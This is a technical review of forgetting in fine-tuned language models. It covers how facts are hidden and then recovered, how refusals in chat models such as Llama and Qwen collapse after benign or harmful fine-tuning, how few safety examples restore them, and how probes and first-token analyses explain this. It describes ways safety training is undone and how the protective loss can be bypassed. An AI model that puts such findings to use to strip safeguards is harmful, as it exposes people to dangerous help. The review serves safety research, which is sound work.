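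The formula is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move in the same direction at the same speed, which is the common shift. In simulations, the formula was within 16% of the true movement until the end of the collapse.

The errors of different facts don't cancel out in the average, because the right answers about the new people all lie in one half of the vocabulary. Before fine-tuning, the network spreads its guesses about these people over both halves, so every error contains the same correction towards the half with the answers. When the new answers come from the whole vocabulary, the old hidden states still move together and nearly as far, but the shift favours one half about ten times less strongly, and the old facts survive.

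The common correction also takes effect much faster than any correction specific to one fact. The average error enters every hidden state with weight $\alpha$, which was 0.5 in most simulations, while a new fact's own error enters its hidden state with weight $1/n$, or 1/128. The network therefore learns what kind of answer to give well before it learns each person's answer.

A small example shows how this hides a fact without damaging it. Suppose that the correct answer to an old question has a logit of 5, its closest rival among the old answers has 3, and an answer of the new type has 2. The common shift adds 4 to all new-type answers:

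| | Correct old answer | Old rival | New-type answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5 | 3 | 2 | Correct old answer |
| With the common shift | 5 | 3 | 6 | New-type answer |
| With the shift removed | 5 | 3 | 2 | Correct old answer |

A test would now record the old fact as forgotten, because the model's probability for the right answer has dropped from 84% to 26%, counting only these three options. But the right answer's score remains 2 higher than that of the old wrong answer, so the model can still tell them apart. Subtracting 4 from the scores of the new-type answers brings the fact back without any relearning.

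Palit and colleagues found this pattern in their models. At the lowest point of the collapse, the associative memory recalled 17% of the facts in A, but it still ranked the right answer first within A's half of the vocabulary for 93% of A's facts. In the attention-only transformer, the figures were 12% and 86%.

### How normalisation withdraws the shift

Normalisation scales every hidden state to the same length, so when one part grows, the rest shrinks. For example, if a hidden state has an individual part of length 3 and no shared part, scaling it to length 1 leaves an individual part of length 1. If it also has a shared part of length 4 at right angles to the individual part, its total length before scaling is 5, and scaling leaves an individual part of length 3/5, or 0.6.

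Early in fine-tuning, this shift helps the model fit the new facts, because their individual parts still point confidently to wrong answers and a larger shared part outweighs them. The shift therefore grows, and at first its growth speeds up. Later the model learns the individual facts, and their individual parts begin to point to the right answers. The shared part now outweighs useful information, so gradient descent reduces the loss by shrinking it. The hidden states for the old facts contain the same shared part, so they move back too. Their individual parts regain influence, and the model gives many of the old answers again.

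Palit and colleagues turn this into an equation for the length $s$ of the common shift, whose sign depends on

$$\sigma\,\bar{\gamma}_{\text{sh}} - s\,\bar{\gamma}_{\text{ind}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the length of the individual parts. The margin $\bar{\gamma}_{\text{sh}}$ measures how far the shared direction favours the right new answers over the model's current guesses, and $\bar{\gamma}_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same thing for the individual parts. The shift grows while the expression is positive. The shared margin soon falls to about zero, because the shared direction can identify the right half of the vocabulary but not the right answer within it. After that, the shift grows while the individual margin is negative and shrinks once it becomes positive. The full version of the equation matched the simulated shift to within 1% of its range.

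The recovery should therefore depend on how much the model has learned, not on the number of steps. Palit and colleagues tested this in the attention-only transformer by varying the learning rate and batch size. The low point came anywhere from step 34 to step 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. With fewer new people, the collapse was shallower and reached its low point after the model had learned a larger share of the new facts. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that adding a handful of new people did little harm. The theory does not explain why higher learning rates made the collapse deeper.

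Recovery is never complete. The force that reverses the shift weakens as the errors on the new facts disappear, so some of the shift remains. The readout also becomes biased towards the new answers, and nothing removes this bias.

### What erosion destroys

Erosion comes from the small overlaps that the approximation above ignores. The individual part of an old key happens to be slightly similar to the individual parts of some new keys, and each of these new facts shifts the old hidden state in a different direction. The shifts also differ from one old fact to the next. Nothing reverses them, so they accumulate for as long as the new facts produce errors. When the associative memory got an old fact in A wrong, it gave the answer to the most similar new fact twice as often as the answer to a random new fact.

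In the example, suppose these nudges lower the correct answer's logit from 5 to 2.5. This is below the old rival's logit of 3, so removing the common shift no longer restores the correct answer.

Palit and colleagues separated the effect of the common shift from that of erosion by deleting the part of the weight change that acts on the shared direction $\mu$. Deleting it at the low point raised recall of A from 17% to 100%. Deleting it after about 1,000 steps raised recall from 55% to 91%. The common shift therefore accounted for 36 of the 45 percentage points still missing at that stage, and erosion for the other 9.

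Preventing the collapse does not prevent erosion. When Palit and colleagues blocked the shared direction throughout training, the collapse disappeared, but after 5,000 steps the network recalled 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% without the block. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts during fine-tuning gave a similar result for the other 112. Recall of those facts at the low point rose from 17% to 50%, but final recall rose only from 54% to 62%.

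*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) reports almost the reverse for classifiers. Replaying a small amount of old data protected the information in their representations, but protecting their answers took far more. The results may differ because examples of the same category share features, so replaying a few could protect the rest. Invented facts are independent of each other, so replaying one person's birthday does nothing to reinforce another's.

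Luo and colleagues give independent evidence that models lose access to knowledge faster than the knowledge erodes. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), they trained transformers on an artificial grammar with several interchangeable ways to expand each symbol, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of these expansions. The models quickly stopped producing the missing expansions, but could still interpret them correctly in text they were given to continue. This ability lasted for orders of magnitude more fine-tuning steps.

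The time until the behaviour disappeared was proportional to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the time until the representations deteriorated was proportional to $1/\eta^2$. Halving the learning rate would therefore double the first time and quadruple the second, so the model would have the knowledge without showing it for longer. Luo and colleagues attribute the slow deterioration of the representations to random noise in the weight updates, a different cause from the one in the associative memory. They saw a similar separation in a model that had learned two languages and was then trained on only one.

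In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) draw much the same distinction for individual features of a network's representations. Training can reduce the capacity a feature occupies, or it can disrupt how later parts of the network use it.

### Taking the shift out of trained models

The associative memory is an extreme case by design, so the tests on transformers matter more. Palit and colleagues measured how fine-tuning had changed the logits for each old fact in A, averaged the change over all facts about the same attribute, and subtracted that average. Subtracting the average removed the collapse in the attention-only transformer and left only the slow decline. In the transformer with feedforward layers, it raised recall at the low point from 53% to 99%. When they instead kept only the average change, the attention-only model still collapsed and recovered,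 but the collapse was shallower.

In the attention-only transformer, restoring the weights that write content into the representations to their values before fine-tuning removed 84% of the common shift, while restoring those that determine where attention goes removed 11%. The collapse is therefore mostly a change in the content the model writes into its representations for each fact, and only slightly a change in which words it attends to.

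Their real language model was OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights. They tracked 422 facts from an existing dataset, 87% of which the model recalled before fine-tuning. They then taught it two kinds of new facts in separate runs. One kind was about invented people with randomly chosen employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages, and the other was about real products and their manufacturers. None of the new answers began with the same token as an answer to a tracked old fact.

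Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93%, although the training data contained none of them, and then collapsed. Before this, for most of the questions it got wrong, the model already ranked the right answer above the other possible answers, but it ranked some continuation that wasn't an answer even higher. Training on any facts corrected this.

Old facts in a pretrained model appear in many phrasings, so there is no single set of logits to average. Palit and colleagues instead took the total change to each weight matrix, found its largest component by singular value decomposition, and subtracted it from the weights. This component made up only about 15% of the squared size of a typical change. The table shows the share of facts the model recalled before and after this edit.

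| New facts | Training step | Old facts, before edit | Old facts, after edit | New facts, before edit | New facts, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Subtracting a random component of the same size had no effect on the old facts, so the recovery probably didn't come from just any disturbance of the weights. The edit also damaged the new facts, but it seems to have done more than return the model to an earlier stage of training. An edited model that recalled 34% of the new facts recalled 88% of the old ones, compared with 73% for the model in ordinary training on products when it had reached the same 34%.

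This is strong evidence that most of the missing facts were still in the weights, but weaker evidence that they come back unaided. For the invented people, recall rose only from 28% at step 80 to 38% at step 400. All of this evidence comes from one fairly small model.

O'Neill and colleagues found traces of unusable facts another way, by measuring the log-probability a model assigned to a plain statement of each fact. In 54 cases where a model had learned a fact but later failed every question about it, a median of 69% of the original gain in log-probability remained. Some of this may have come from the later training, if it made sentences of that kind more likely in general. A remaining gain in log-probability is also weaker evidence than a recovered answer.

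### When the loss lasts

With the real products, the old facts never came back during training, even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues attribute this to the link between a type of product and its type of manufacturer, such as a car and a carmaker. Because of this link, the shared direction can help the model choose among the new answers, whereas with invented people it could only indicate the right group. Since the shift stays useful, training never reverses it. The edit still restored most of the old facts, so they were still stored but hidden. The same shift that helps a model generalise to new facts may prevent it from regaining access to old ones. But the products also differed from the invented people in other ways, and Palit and colleagues acknowledge that one of these could be responsible.

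Permanent loss should be the main problem when the new data interfere with old facts one by one rather than pushing the model in a common direction, or when the old and new facts share the same pool of answers. It should also grow with the length of training, as erosion accumulates. The number of training examples is therefore a poor guide to the damage unless we also have some idea of what the examples have in common. O'Neill and colleagues similarly found that after training on ten later facts, accuracy on an earlier fact was 8% to 9% if the later training repeated each new fact in fixed wording, and 44% to 48% if it used varied examples. How they had taught the earlier fact made no clear difference.

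Palit and colleagues suggest that their common shift may be one form of the lost task alignment that Zheng and colleagues describe, but the two experiments don't fully match. Zheng and colleagues drew the attributes of their old and new people from the same lists, so the new answers used the same vocabulary as the old facts. Under that condition, Palit and colleagues found slow, steady forgetting, while Zheng and colleagues saw a sudden collapse. Zheng and colleagues' new data may have had something else in common, or the scale may matter, since they used 20,000 new people rather than 500. Subtracting the average change in the logits from their model would be a good way to test whether a common shift caused the collapse.

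Either explanation is harder to apply to safety training, because both teams used facts to study their models' internals. A model stores thousands of facts with different answers, but it gives much the same refusal to thousands of different requests, so it isn't obvious what would correspond to an old answer keeping its lead over a rival. Benign fine-tuning, in which every example complies with the request, might shift all representations towards compliance. That shift would remain useful for every new example, as with the real products, so training would not reverse it. Refusals would then stay hidden until somebody retrained the model to refuse. Testing this guess requires measurements on chat models that have stopped refusing.

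## How refusals disappear and return in aligned models

The idea that a model can lose its refusals and quickly regain them comes from a very small experiment. Zheng and colleagues repeated a test that Qi and colleagues had devised, using Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta chat model with about 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned the model on ten short examples, none explicitly harmful, and then gave it the requests in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0% to 99.8%.

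To restore the refusals, they drew ten requests at random from a different set of harmful instructions and gave them to the original model, which refused them all. They then fine-tuned the damaged model on those ten refusals for as long as the run that had damaged it. The ASR fell to 0.77%, or about four of AdvBench's 520 requests. These figures are averages over three runs.

The test requests had the same format as the ten damaging examples, so the model might have kept more of its refusals on requests in other formats. The recovery examples did not use that format, but the model still refused the test requests after recovery, so refusal had spread to requests that looked different from those in the recovery data.

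The ASR here counts every response that fails to refuse, so a vague or useless answer raises it as much as a dangerous one. The recovered model may also refuse too much. One of the ten supposedly harmful requests asked how to evict a tenant legally. The original model declined, as though the question had been about illegal eviction, and that mistaken refusal went into the recovery data. Zheng and colleagues used the same number of examples and the same amount of training to remove refusals as to restore them, so ten examples can evidently change this model's behavior a lot in either direction. The speed of the recovery is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the original safety training survived.

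### A hundred ordinary examples

Researchers wrote the ten damaging examples to undermine refusals, but most people who fine-tune a chat model aren't trying to do that. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied accidental loss of refusals in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They prepared three versions each of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. One was the model as released, and the other two had extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal.

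Guo and colleagues measured attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful instructions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The released models had an ASR of 6% to 7%, and the versions with extra safety training had 0%. They then fine-tuned all six models on 100 examples from a widely used collection of everyday instructions and answers. They ran everything twice with different random seeds and averaged the results.

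The first row of the table comes from Zheng and colleagues' test with ten damaging examples, and the other rows come from Guo and colleagues' tests with 100 ordinary ones. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The refusal phrase is a fixed apology that the researchers placed at the start of the fine-tuned model's answer, without retraining the model.

| Model | Extra safety examples | ASR before | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after ten safety examples | ASR with refusal phrase | MMLU before and after fine-tuning |
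|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | none | 0% | 99.8% | 0.8% | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 0% | | 69%, 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 0% | 34.9% | 66%, 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 0% | 2.1% | 63%, 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 0% | | 74%, 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 0% | | 74%, 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 0% | | 74%, 69% |

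Guo and colleagues report the recovery to 0% for both model families as a whole, not version by version.

Fine-tuning on a second collection of ordinary data did about as much damage, with ASRs between 64% and 80%. The kind of safety training made little difference either. Guo and colleagues aligned one Llama model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no reinforcement learning. Its ASR rose from 0% to 67% after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples.

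More safety training didn't reliably protect the refusals. After fine-tuning, the Llama version with 10,000 extra safety examples had a lower ASR than the released version. The same number of extra examples helped Qwen very little, and on the first collection its ASR was slightly higher than the released version's. The versions with 256 extra examples had higher ASRs than the released models in all four comparisons (two models, each with two collections). Some of these differences are small, and there were only two runs. In another comparison in the paper, random sets of 100 examples gave ASRs of 76%, 83% and 63% for the three Llama versions, up to four points away from the figures in the table. Still, these results weaken the intuition that a behaviour learned from 100,000 examples must be hard to remove.

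### What happened to other abilities

Guo and colleagues describe refusals as collapsing while general abilities decline only mildly, which fits Qwen better than Llama. Qwen lost 3 to 5 points on MMLU, while Llama lost 14 to 16. Guessing scores about 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, so Llama's fall from 69% to 55% erased nearly a third of the released model's margin over guessing, a loss an ordinary user would probably notice.

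MMLU tests knowledge from pretraining, so Guo and colleagues also looked for a skill that, like refusal, came from later fine-tuning. They trained both models on science questions and then on the 100 ordinary examples. Llama's accuracy on the science questions fell from 91% to 77%, and Qwen's from 96% to 91%. These losses are again much smaller than the loss of refusals, but Llama had scored 93% before any science training, which weakens the comparison because the test measured an ability it already had.

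The two kinds of damage also happen at different speeds. Nearly all the loss of refusals happened within the first 100 ordinary examples. After 5,000, the ASR was 68% to 75% for the Llama versions and 58% to 69% for the Qwen versions, on average slightly lower than after 100. General knowledge kept falling, to around 50% on MMLU for Qwen and to between 28% and 31% for Llama, which is barely better than guessing. This closely resembles the fast collapse and slow erosion that Palit and colleagues saw in recall of facts, although the cause may be different.

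Forgetting also makes a high attack success rate (ASR) harder to interpret. A Llama model that has forgotten most of its general knowledge may comply with a dangerous request but give a wrong or useless answer. The ASR measures how often a model complies, and is a much weaker guide to how much harm its answers could do.

### Getting the refusals back

Training on ten safety examples reduced the attack success rate to 0% in models that had been fine-tuned on 100 ordinary examples. After fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary examples, 50 safety examples were enough to restore refusals.

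As expected, the 50 refusal examples did not bring back general knowledge. Of the two Llama versions with extra safety training, one scored 31% on MMLU before the repair and 33% after it, and the other scored 28% both times. A model can therefore regain its refusals while most of the other damage remains, so a good safety score after a repair does not show that its other abilities have recovered.

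The repair sometimes lowered scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The Llama version with 10,000 extra safety examples dropped from 66% to 56%, and the matching Qwen version from 79% to 66%, while the versions with 256 extra examples improved slightly. Guo and colleagues treat the drops as an exception to a generally harmless repair. They did not measure over-refusal, so the ASR of 0% may overstate the recovery.

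Adding the refusal phrase requires no training. Forcing the answer to begin with an apology lowered the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% for the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the version with 10,000. Because a fixed apology contains no information about which requests are dangerous, Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had left the model's recognition of harmful requests intact but disrupted the step from recognition to refusal.

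But starting an answer with "I'm sorry" makes a refusal a natural way to continue, perhaps even for a model that never had safety training. The phrase still reveals a benefit of the larger safety set that the ASR after fine-tuning mostly hides. Both versions of Llama had lost most of their refusals, but when their answers began with the apology, the version trained on 10,000 safety examples refused almost every time, while the other still answered about a third of the requests. This is a single comparison on one model. If it holds up, extra safety training may do more to make refusals easy to restore than to keep them from disappearing.

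*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a single safety example returns a model's attack success rate (ASR) to its level before fine-tuning, with no loss of usefulness, even when the model had trained on large amounts of openly harmful data. The tests included Llama 2 7B Chat and models from the Mistral and Qwen families, and the number of harmful examples made no difference. One refusal can't teach a model to tell dangerous requests from safe ones, so either the model already had that distinction, from safety training or from pretraining, or it learned to over-refuse.

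### How much the loss varies

Benign fine-tuning doesn't always break refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five ordinary datasets, producing 138 versions. The attack success rate rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them, but many of the other 54 hardly changed.

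Much of the difference came from the type of data. Most of the runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Across the seven main models, LoRA training on general instructions passed the 10-point threshold in 54 of 63 runs. Training on narrow tasks, such as exam questions, mostly left refusals in place, though one model still lost many of them. Results also varied with the random seed. Three runs that differed only in their seed typically ended up 5 points apart in ASR, and 26 points apart in the worst case. Guo and colleagues' averages over two runs could therefore be off by several points, but an error that size would not explain a rise from 0% to 60% or more.

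When Cao and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on general instructions, its attack success rate rose from 0.7% to between 53% and 84%. This independently confirms Guo and colleagues' result on the same model, with different harmful requests and different judges. Cao and colleagues also measured success more strictly than Zheng and colleagues did, counting only answers that tried to fulfil the request and putting evasive or incoherent ones in separate categories.

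ASRs from different papers are hard to compare because results can depend heavily on the choice of test. On HEx-PHI, the released models in Guo and colleagues' study had an ASR of only 6% to 7%. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, the released model refused only 45% of the time. Training on 10,000 safety examples raised its refusal rate to 90%, and training on 100 ordinary examples then lowered it to 47%, about where it had been at release. On HEx-PHI, the same sequence also removed most of the safety gained from the extra training, but it left the model far less safe than at release.

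### The order of training and the groups that lose most

Guo and colleagues always put safety training before ordinary training, the same order as when outsiders adapt a released model. Earlier experiments by Ung and colleagues, from 2024, suggest that this is the worse order. In all nine of their pairings, performance fell more on the safety task when it came first (about 18 points on average) than on the ability task when that came first (about 4 points).

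The losses varied widely between pairings, and Ung and colleagues suspect that the format of the tasks contributed. When two tasks both require the model to choose a lettered answer, training on the second may help preserve the response style learned from the first. The results therefore don't prove that safety is inherently more fragile. They do give developers a reason to put safety training last, but once the weights are released, other people can fine-tune the model further.

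The losses also varied across social groups. Ung and colleagues defined biased forgetting as the drop in accuracy for one group minus the average drop on the task. If accuracy falls by 38 points on average and by 48 for statements about one group, the biased forgetting for that group is 10 points, about the largest value they found.

One task was to label statements about 13 groups as toxic or not toxic. Whichever ability task came second, accuracy fell most for statements about Muslims, and statements about Jewish people and Native Americans were also among the worst affected. Another task tested for stereotypes in nine categories. Age and disability were always among the four categories that lost most, while religion was always among the four that lost least. Together, these results don't support the conclusion that fine-tuning removes protection from religious groups in general. They do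 suggest that an average safety score can hide a much larger loss for some of the people safety training is meant to protect.

These losses were reversible too. When Ung and colleagues trained the model on the safety task again in a third round, a random 5% of the task's training data nearly restored the original accuracy. That is only about 110 examples for the two multiple-choice tasks. The model had already trained on these examples in the first round, so the experiment didn't test whether new ones would also restore accuracy.

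### Larger models and reasoning models

Almost all of this evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion weights, which are small by current standards. Cao and colleagues also measured the loss of refusals in models of up to 32 billion weights. LoRA training on general instructions raised the ASR of their largest model, Qwen3 32B, from 2% to between 13% and 22%, and that of the 8-billion-weight version from 3% to between 23% and 34%. Larger models may keep their refusals somewhat better, but these two also differed in training. The smaller one had learned from larger Qwen3 models, while the 32B model had its own supervised and reinforcement training. Cao and colleagues left the restoration of refusals to future work.

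Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps can contain harmful help even if the final answer is a refusal. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) judged both the steps and the final answers of VibeThinker-3B, a small model made by training Qwen 2.5 3B extensively in reasoning. They found 15.4% of its responses to harmful requests unsafe, compared with 10.5% for the original Qwen model. After safety training on 30 prompts, half of them harmless, VibeThinker's rate fell to 9.9% and its accuracy in mathematics hardly changed.

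Although it used only 30 prompts, this recovery differs from the ten-example tests in almost every respect. The loss was only about 5 points to begin with, and the training generated and scored 90,000 responses to those prompts. Latif and colleagues ran the training once, on one model, and used the same language model to reward answers in training and judge them in the test. They also say that their experiment can't measure over-refusal, which needs a separate test.

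*ThinkSafe* (2026) restores safety in Qwen3 reasoning models by instructing each model to refuse harmful prompts and then training it on its own refusals. The method depends on the models still being able to refuse when told to, but it does not test how few examples are enough to restore safety.

No experiment from 2026 seems to have taken a reasoning model through the whole sequence of benign fine-tuning, loss of refusals and recovery from a handful of examples. None seems to have tested quick recovery after benign fine-tuning in models much larger than 8 billion weights, either. *Safety at One Shot* comes closest and reports that model size makes no difference, but its models had been trained on harmful data.

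The researchers acknowledge most of the other gaps. Guo and colleagues tested two model families in English and covered supervised safety training and DPO, but not reinforcement learning from human feedback, which many developers use. Cao and colleagues also worked only in English, and excluded reasoning models from their conclusions about behaviour. Both teams used language models to judge the answers, and neither reports a check by human readers. Cao and colleagues compared two judges from different developers, which agreed on 98.7% of the answers after LoRA training and on 93.3% after full fine-tuning, where the answers were less fluent. Errors as frequent as these disagreements could shift an ASR by a few points, but they couldn't produce the collapses in the table. However, both judges could make the same errors, which this comparison would not detect.

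## What changes inside a model that stops refusing

A model that has stopped refusing may no longer distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them and answer anyway. The attack success rate (ASR) can't show which has happened. Measurements inside fine-tuned models now suggest fairly strongly that the model still makes the distinction, and that fine-tuning changes something between that distinction and the answer. Researchers disagree about where in the network this change happens, and nobody has a fully convincing explanation of why ordinary training data cause it.

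### Recognising harm and refusing

A concept or behaviour often corresponds to a direction in a model's activation space, where each point is a possible internal representation. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that one such direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, vague requests and requests beyond the model's abilities, and found that their directions differ. But pushing representations along any of these directions had much the same effect, so a single direction is still a decent approximation.

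A direction can control refusal without representing harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by reading representations at two points in the input. Chat software wraps each request in a template, which ends with a few fixed tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. At the last token of the request, representations cluster by whether the request is harmful. At the last token of the template, where the model computes the first token of its answer, they cluster by whether the model is about to refuse. A harmful request that the model doesn't refuse is therefore grouped with harmful requests at the first point and with harmless ones at the second.

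To check that the two directions have different effects, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a given request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Moving a harmless request's representation along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while moving it along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". The first result is convincing, but the second is weaker evidence because a model pushed towards refusal may also produce "No".

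Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harmfulness signal. Cao and colleagues asked whether the same holds for benign fine-tuning. They trained linear probes on each of their eight chat models to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied the frozen probes to all 138 fine-tuned versions. A frozen probe also shows whether the information has kept its old form, which a probe retrained on each version would not.

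The frozen probes worked as well as ever at the last token of the request. In every version of the model, they ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 99.8% of the time, including one version that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

At the last token of the template, the picture was different. Cao and colleagues measured how far apart the probe's scores for the two kinds of request were, relative to the spread of the scores:

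$$d' = \frac{\text{mean score of harmful requests} - \text{mean score of harmless requests}}{\text{spread of the scores}}$$

Suppose the means are 10 units apart in the original model and the spread is 2, so $d'$ is 5. In a typical version that lost refusals, the gap shrank to 53% of its original size and the spread grew by 30%. Those changes would reduce $d'$ to about 5.3/2.6, or 2, which is 41% of its original value. The measured median was 38% of the original $d'$ for versions whose ASR had risen by at least 10 points, and 87% for the others. Across all 138 versions, larger increases in ASR were associated with less remaining separation (rank correlation −0.87).

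The loss came from the representations of harmful requests, which moved towards those of harmless ones. On a scale where the original model's average harmless request scores 0 and its average harmful request scores 1, the harmful requests that a fine-tuned model answered had a median score of 0.39 at the template's last token, compared with 0.62 for those it refused. A few tokens earlier, at the end of the request, the answered ones still scored 0.95.

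Harmless requests stayed where they were, which is evidence against the simplest way of explaining lost refusals by a common shift like the one seen with facts. If benign fine-tuning pushed every representation equally towards compliance, harmless requests should have moved too, and harmful ones should all have moved by about the same amount. A probe measures only one direction, so there could still be a common shift in another direction.

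Fine-tuning should cause some change at the template's last token in any case, because it trains the model on answers, which start there. Cao and colleagues therefore froze a second set of probes that detected whether a request was longer than usual, which is unrelated to harm. The separation of these probes there also fell, to 72% in versions that kept refusals and 58% in versions that lost them. The harm signal fell less than this when refusals survived and much more when they didn't, so general disturbance doesn't explain its decline.

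High probe scores can overstate how much of the harm signal a model retains. The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* warns that such probes may pick up superficial wording, which helps only on requests from the same sources. Cao and colleagues' probes were less accurate on requests from other collections, even in the original models. On those requests, versions that had lost refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% at the end of the template. The contrast between the two positions holds, but calling the harm signal "intact" slightly overstates how much remains.

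A more basic limit is that finding information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, and they point out that probes can detect harmfulness even in base models, which have had no safety training.

### The first few tokens of the answer

The end of the template matters because the opening of an answer strongly influences the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a follow-up to the work that first showed benign fine-tuning weakening refusals. "Deep" here means further into the answer, not deeper in the network's layers.

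They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer, and compared a chat model's predictions at every token of the answer with those of its base model. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as they differ. At token $k$ of answer $y$ to request $x$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

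where $\pi$ stands for a model's probabilities for the next token and $y_{<k}$ for the answer so far. In both Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

Safety training can make harmful answers rare by changing only how a response opens. Suppose the base model opens with a compliant phrase with probability 0.5 and then completes the harmful answer with probability 0.4, for an overall probability of 0.2. Cutting the first probability to 0.001 cuts the overall probability to 0.0004, even if the second stays at 0.4. Ordinary safety training doesn't penalise leaving the second probability unchanged, because people don't write example refusals that start with half a harmful answer, and a model that has learned to open with an apology almost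 never produces a harmful opening for reinforcement learning to penalise.

The weakness appears when an answer already has a harmful opening. Llama 2 7B Chat continued with harmful content 42% of the time after five tokens of a harmful answer and 57% of the time after 40. The same shortcut makes base models answer fewer harmful requests when their answers start with a refusal phrase. Llama 2's base model went from answering 69% of harmful requests to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase, and Gemma's went from 85% to between 1% and 14%.

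In these results, an apology has much the same effect on models with no safety training to preserve, which confirms the doubt about what Guo and colleagues inferred from their refusal phrase. The frozen probes are much better evidence that fine-tuned models still recognise harm.

Fine-tuning on harmful answers affects the same few tokens most. A safety-trained model gives the opening of a compliant answer a very low probability, so the loss and gradient there are large. The attack success rate (ASR) against Llama 2 rose from 1.5% to 88% within six gradient steps. Qi and colleagues suggest that the early tokens also contribute to the loss of safety from fine-tuning on benign data.

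They tried two remedies. One extends safety training further into the answer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples in which the answer often begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions and the model's own original answers to them. The model then continued a harmful opening only 3% to 5% of the time. It also resisted two other kinds of attack better, though one of them still succeeded on almost a fifth of requests. Its win rate in a standard test of usefulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The model lost less safety in later benign fine-tuning than the original did, but harmful fine-tuning could still make it unsafe.

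*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar deepening from preference training in planned stages. Compared with standard training, its measure of how strongly a model suppresses an unsafe answer between tokens 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. This helps against answers that open harmfully, but it doesn't show that the safety training survives further fine-tuning.

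The other remedy leaves the model alone and changes the fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues replaced the usual training loss with one that scales the gradient at each token $t$ of a training answer by a weight:

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before fine-tuning and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the model during it. At the start the two models are identical, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds normally. As the new model makes the training token more probable than the aligned model did, the weight shrinks, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink sooner. Suppose fine-tuning has raised a token's probability from 1% to 10%. With $\beta_t = 2$, which Qi and colleagues used for the second to fifth tokens, the weight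 is 0.02 and learning at that token has nearly stopped. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, which they used after the fifth token, the weight is 0.89.

| Llama 2 7B Chat fine-tuned on | ASR, ordinary fine-tuning | ASR, protected first tokens | Task score, ordinary | Task score, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 4.6% | | |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
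| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning prevents most of the loss of refusals, which is the best evidence that those tokens help cause it. Fine-tuning still improved the model almost as much as it would have without the protection, except in mathematics, where the gain was about a quarter smaller. The method suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but someone who holds the weights can avoid it by using the ordinary loss function.

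A model may also still register harm while producing a harmful answer. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), inserting the template tokens that open the model's turn into the middle of an answer exposes a clear signal of harmfulness, which gets stronger as the answer gets longer. The signal is much less clear in the answer's own tokens.

### Three measurements of the damage

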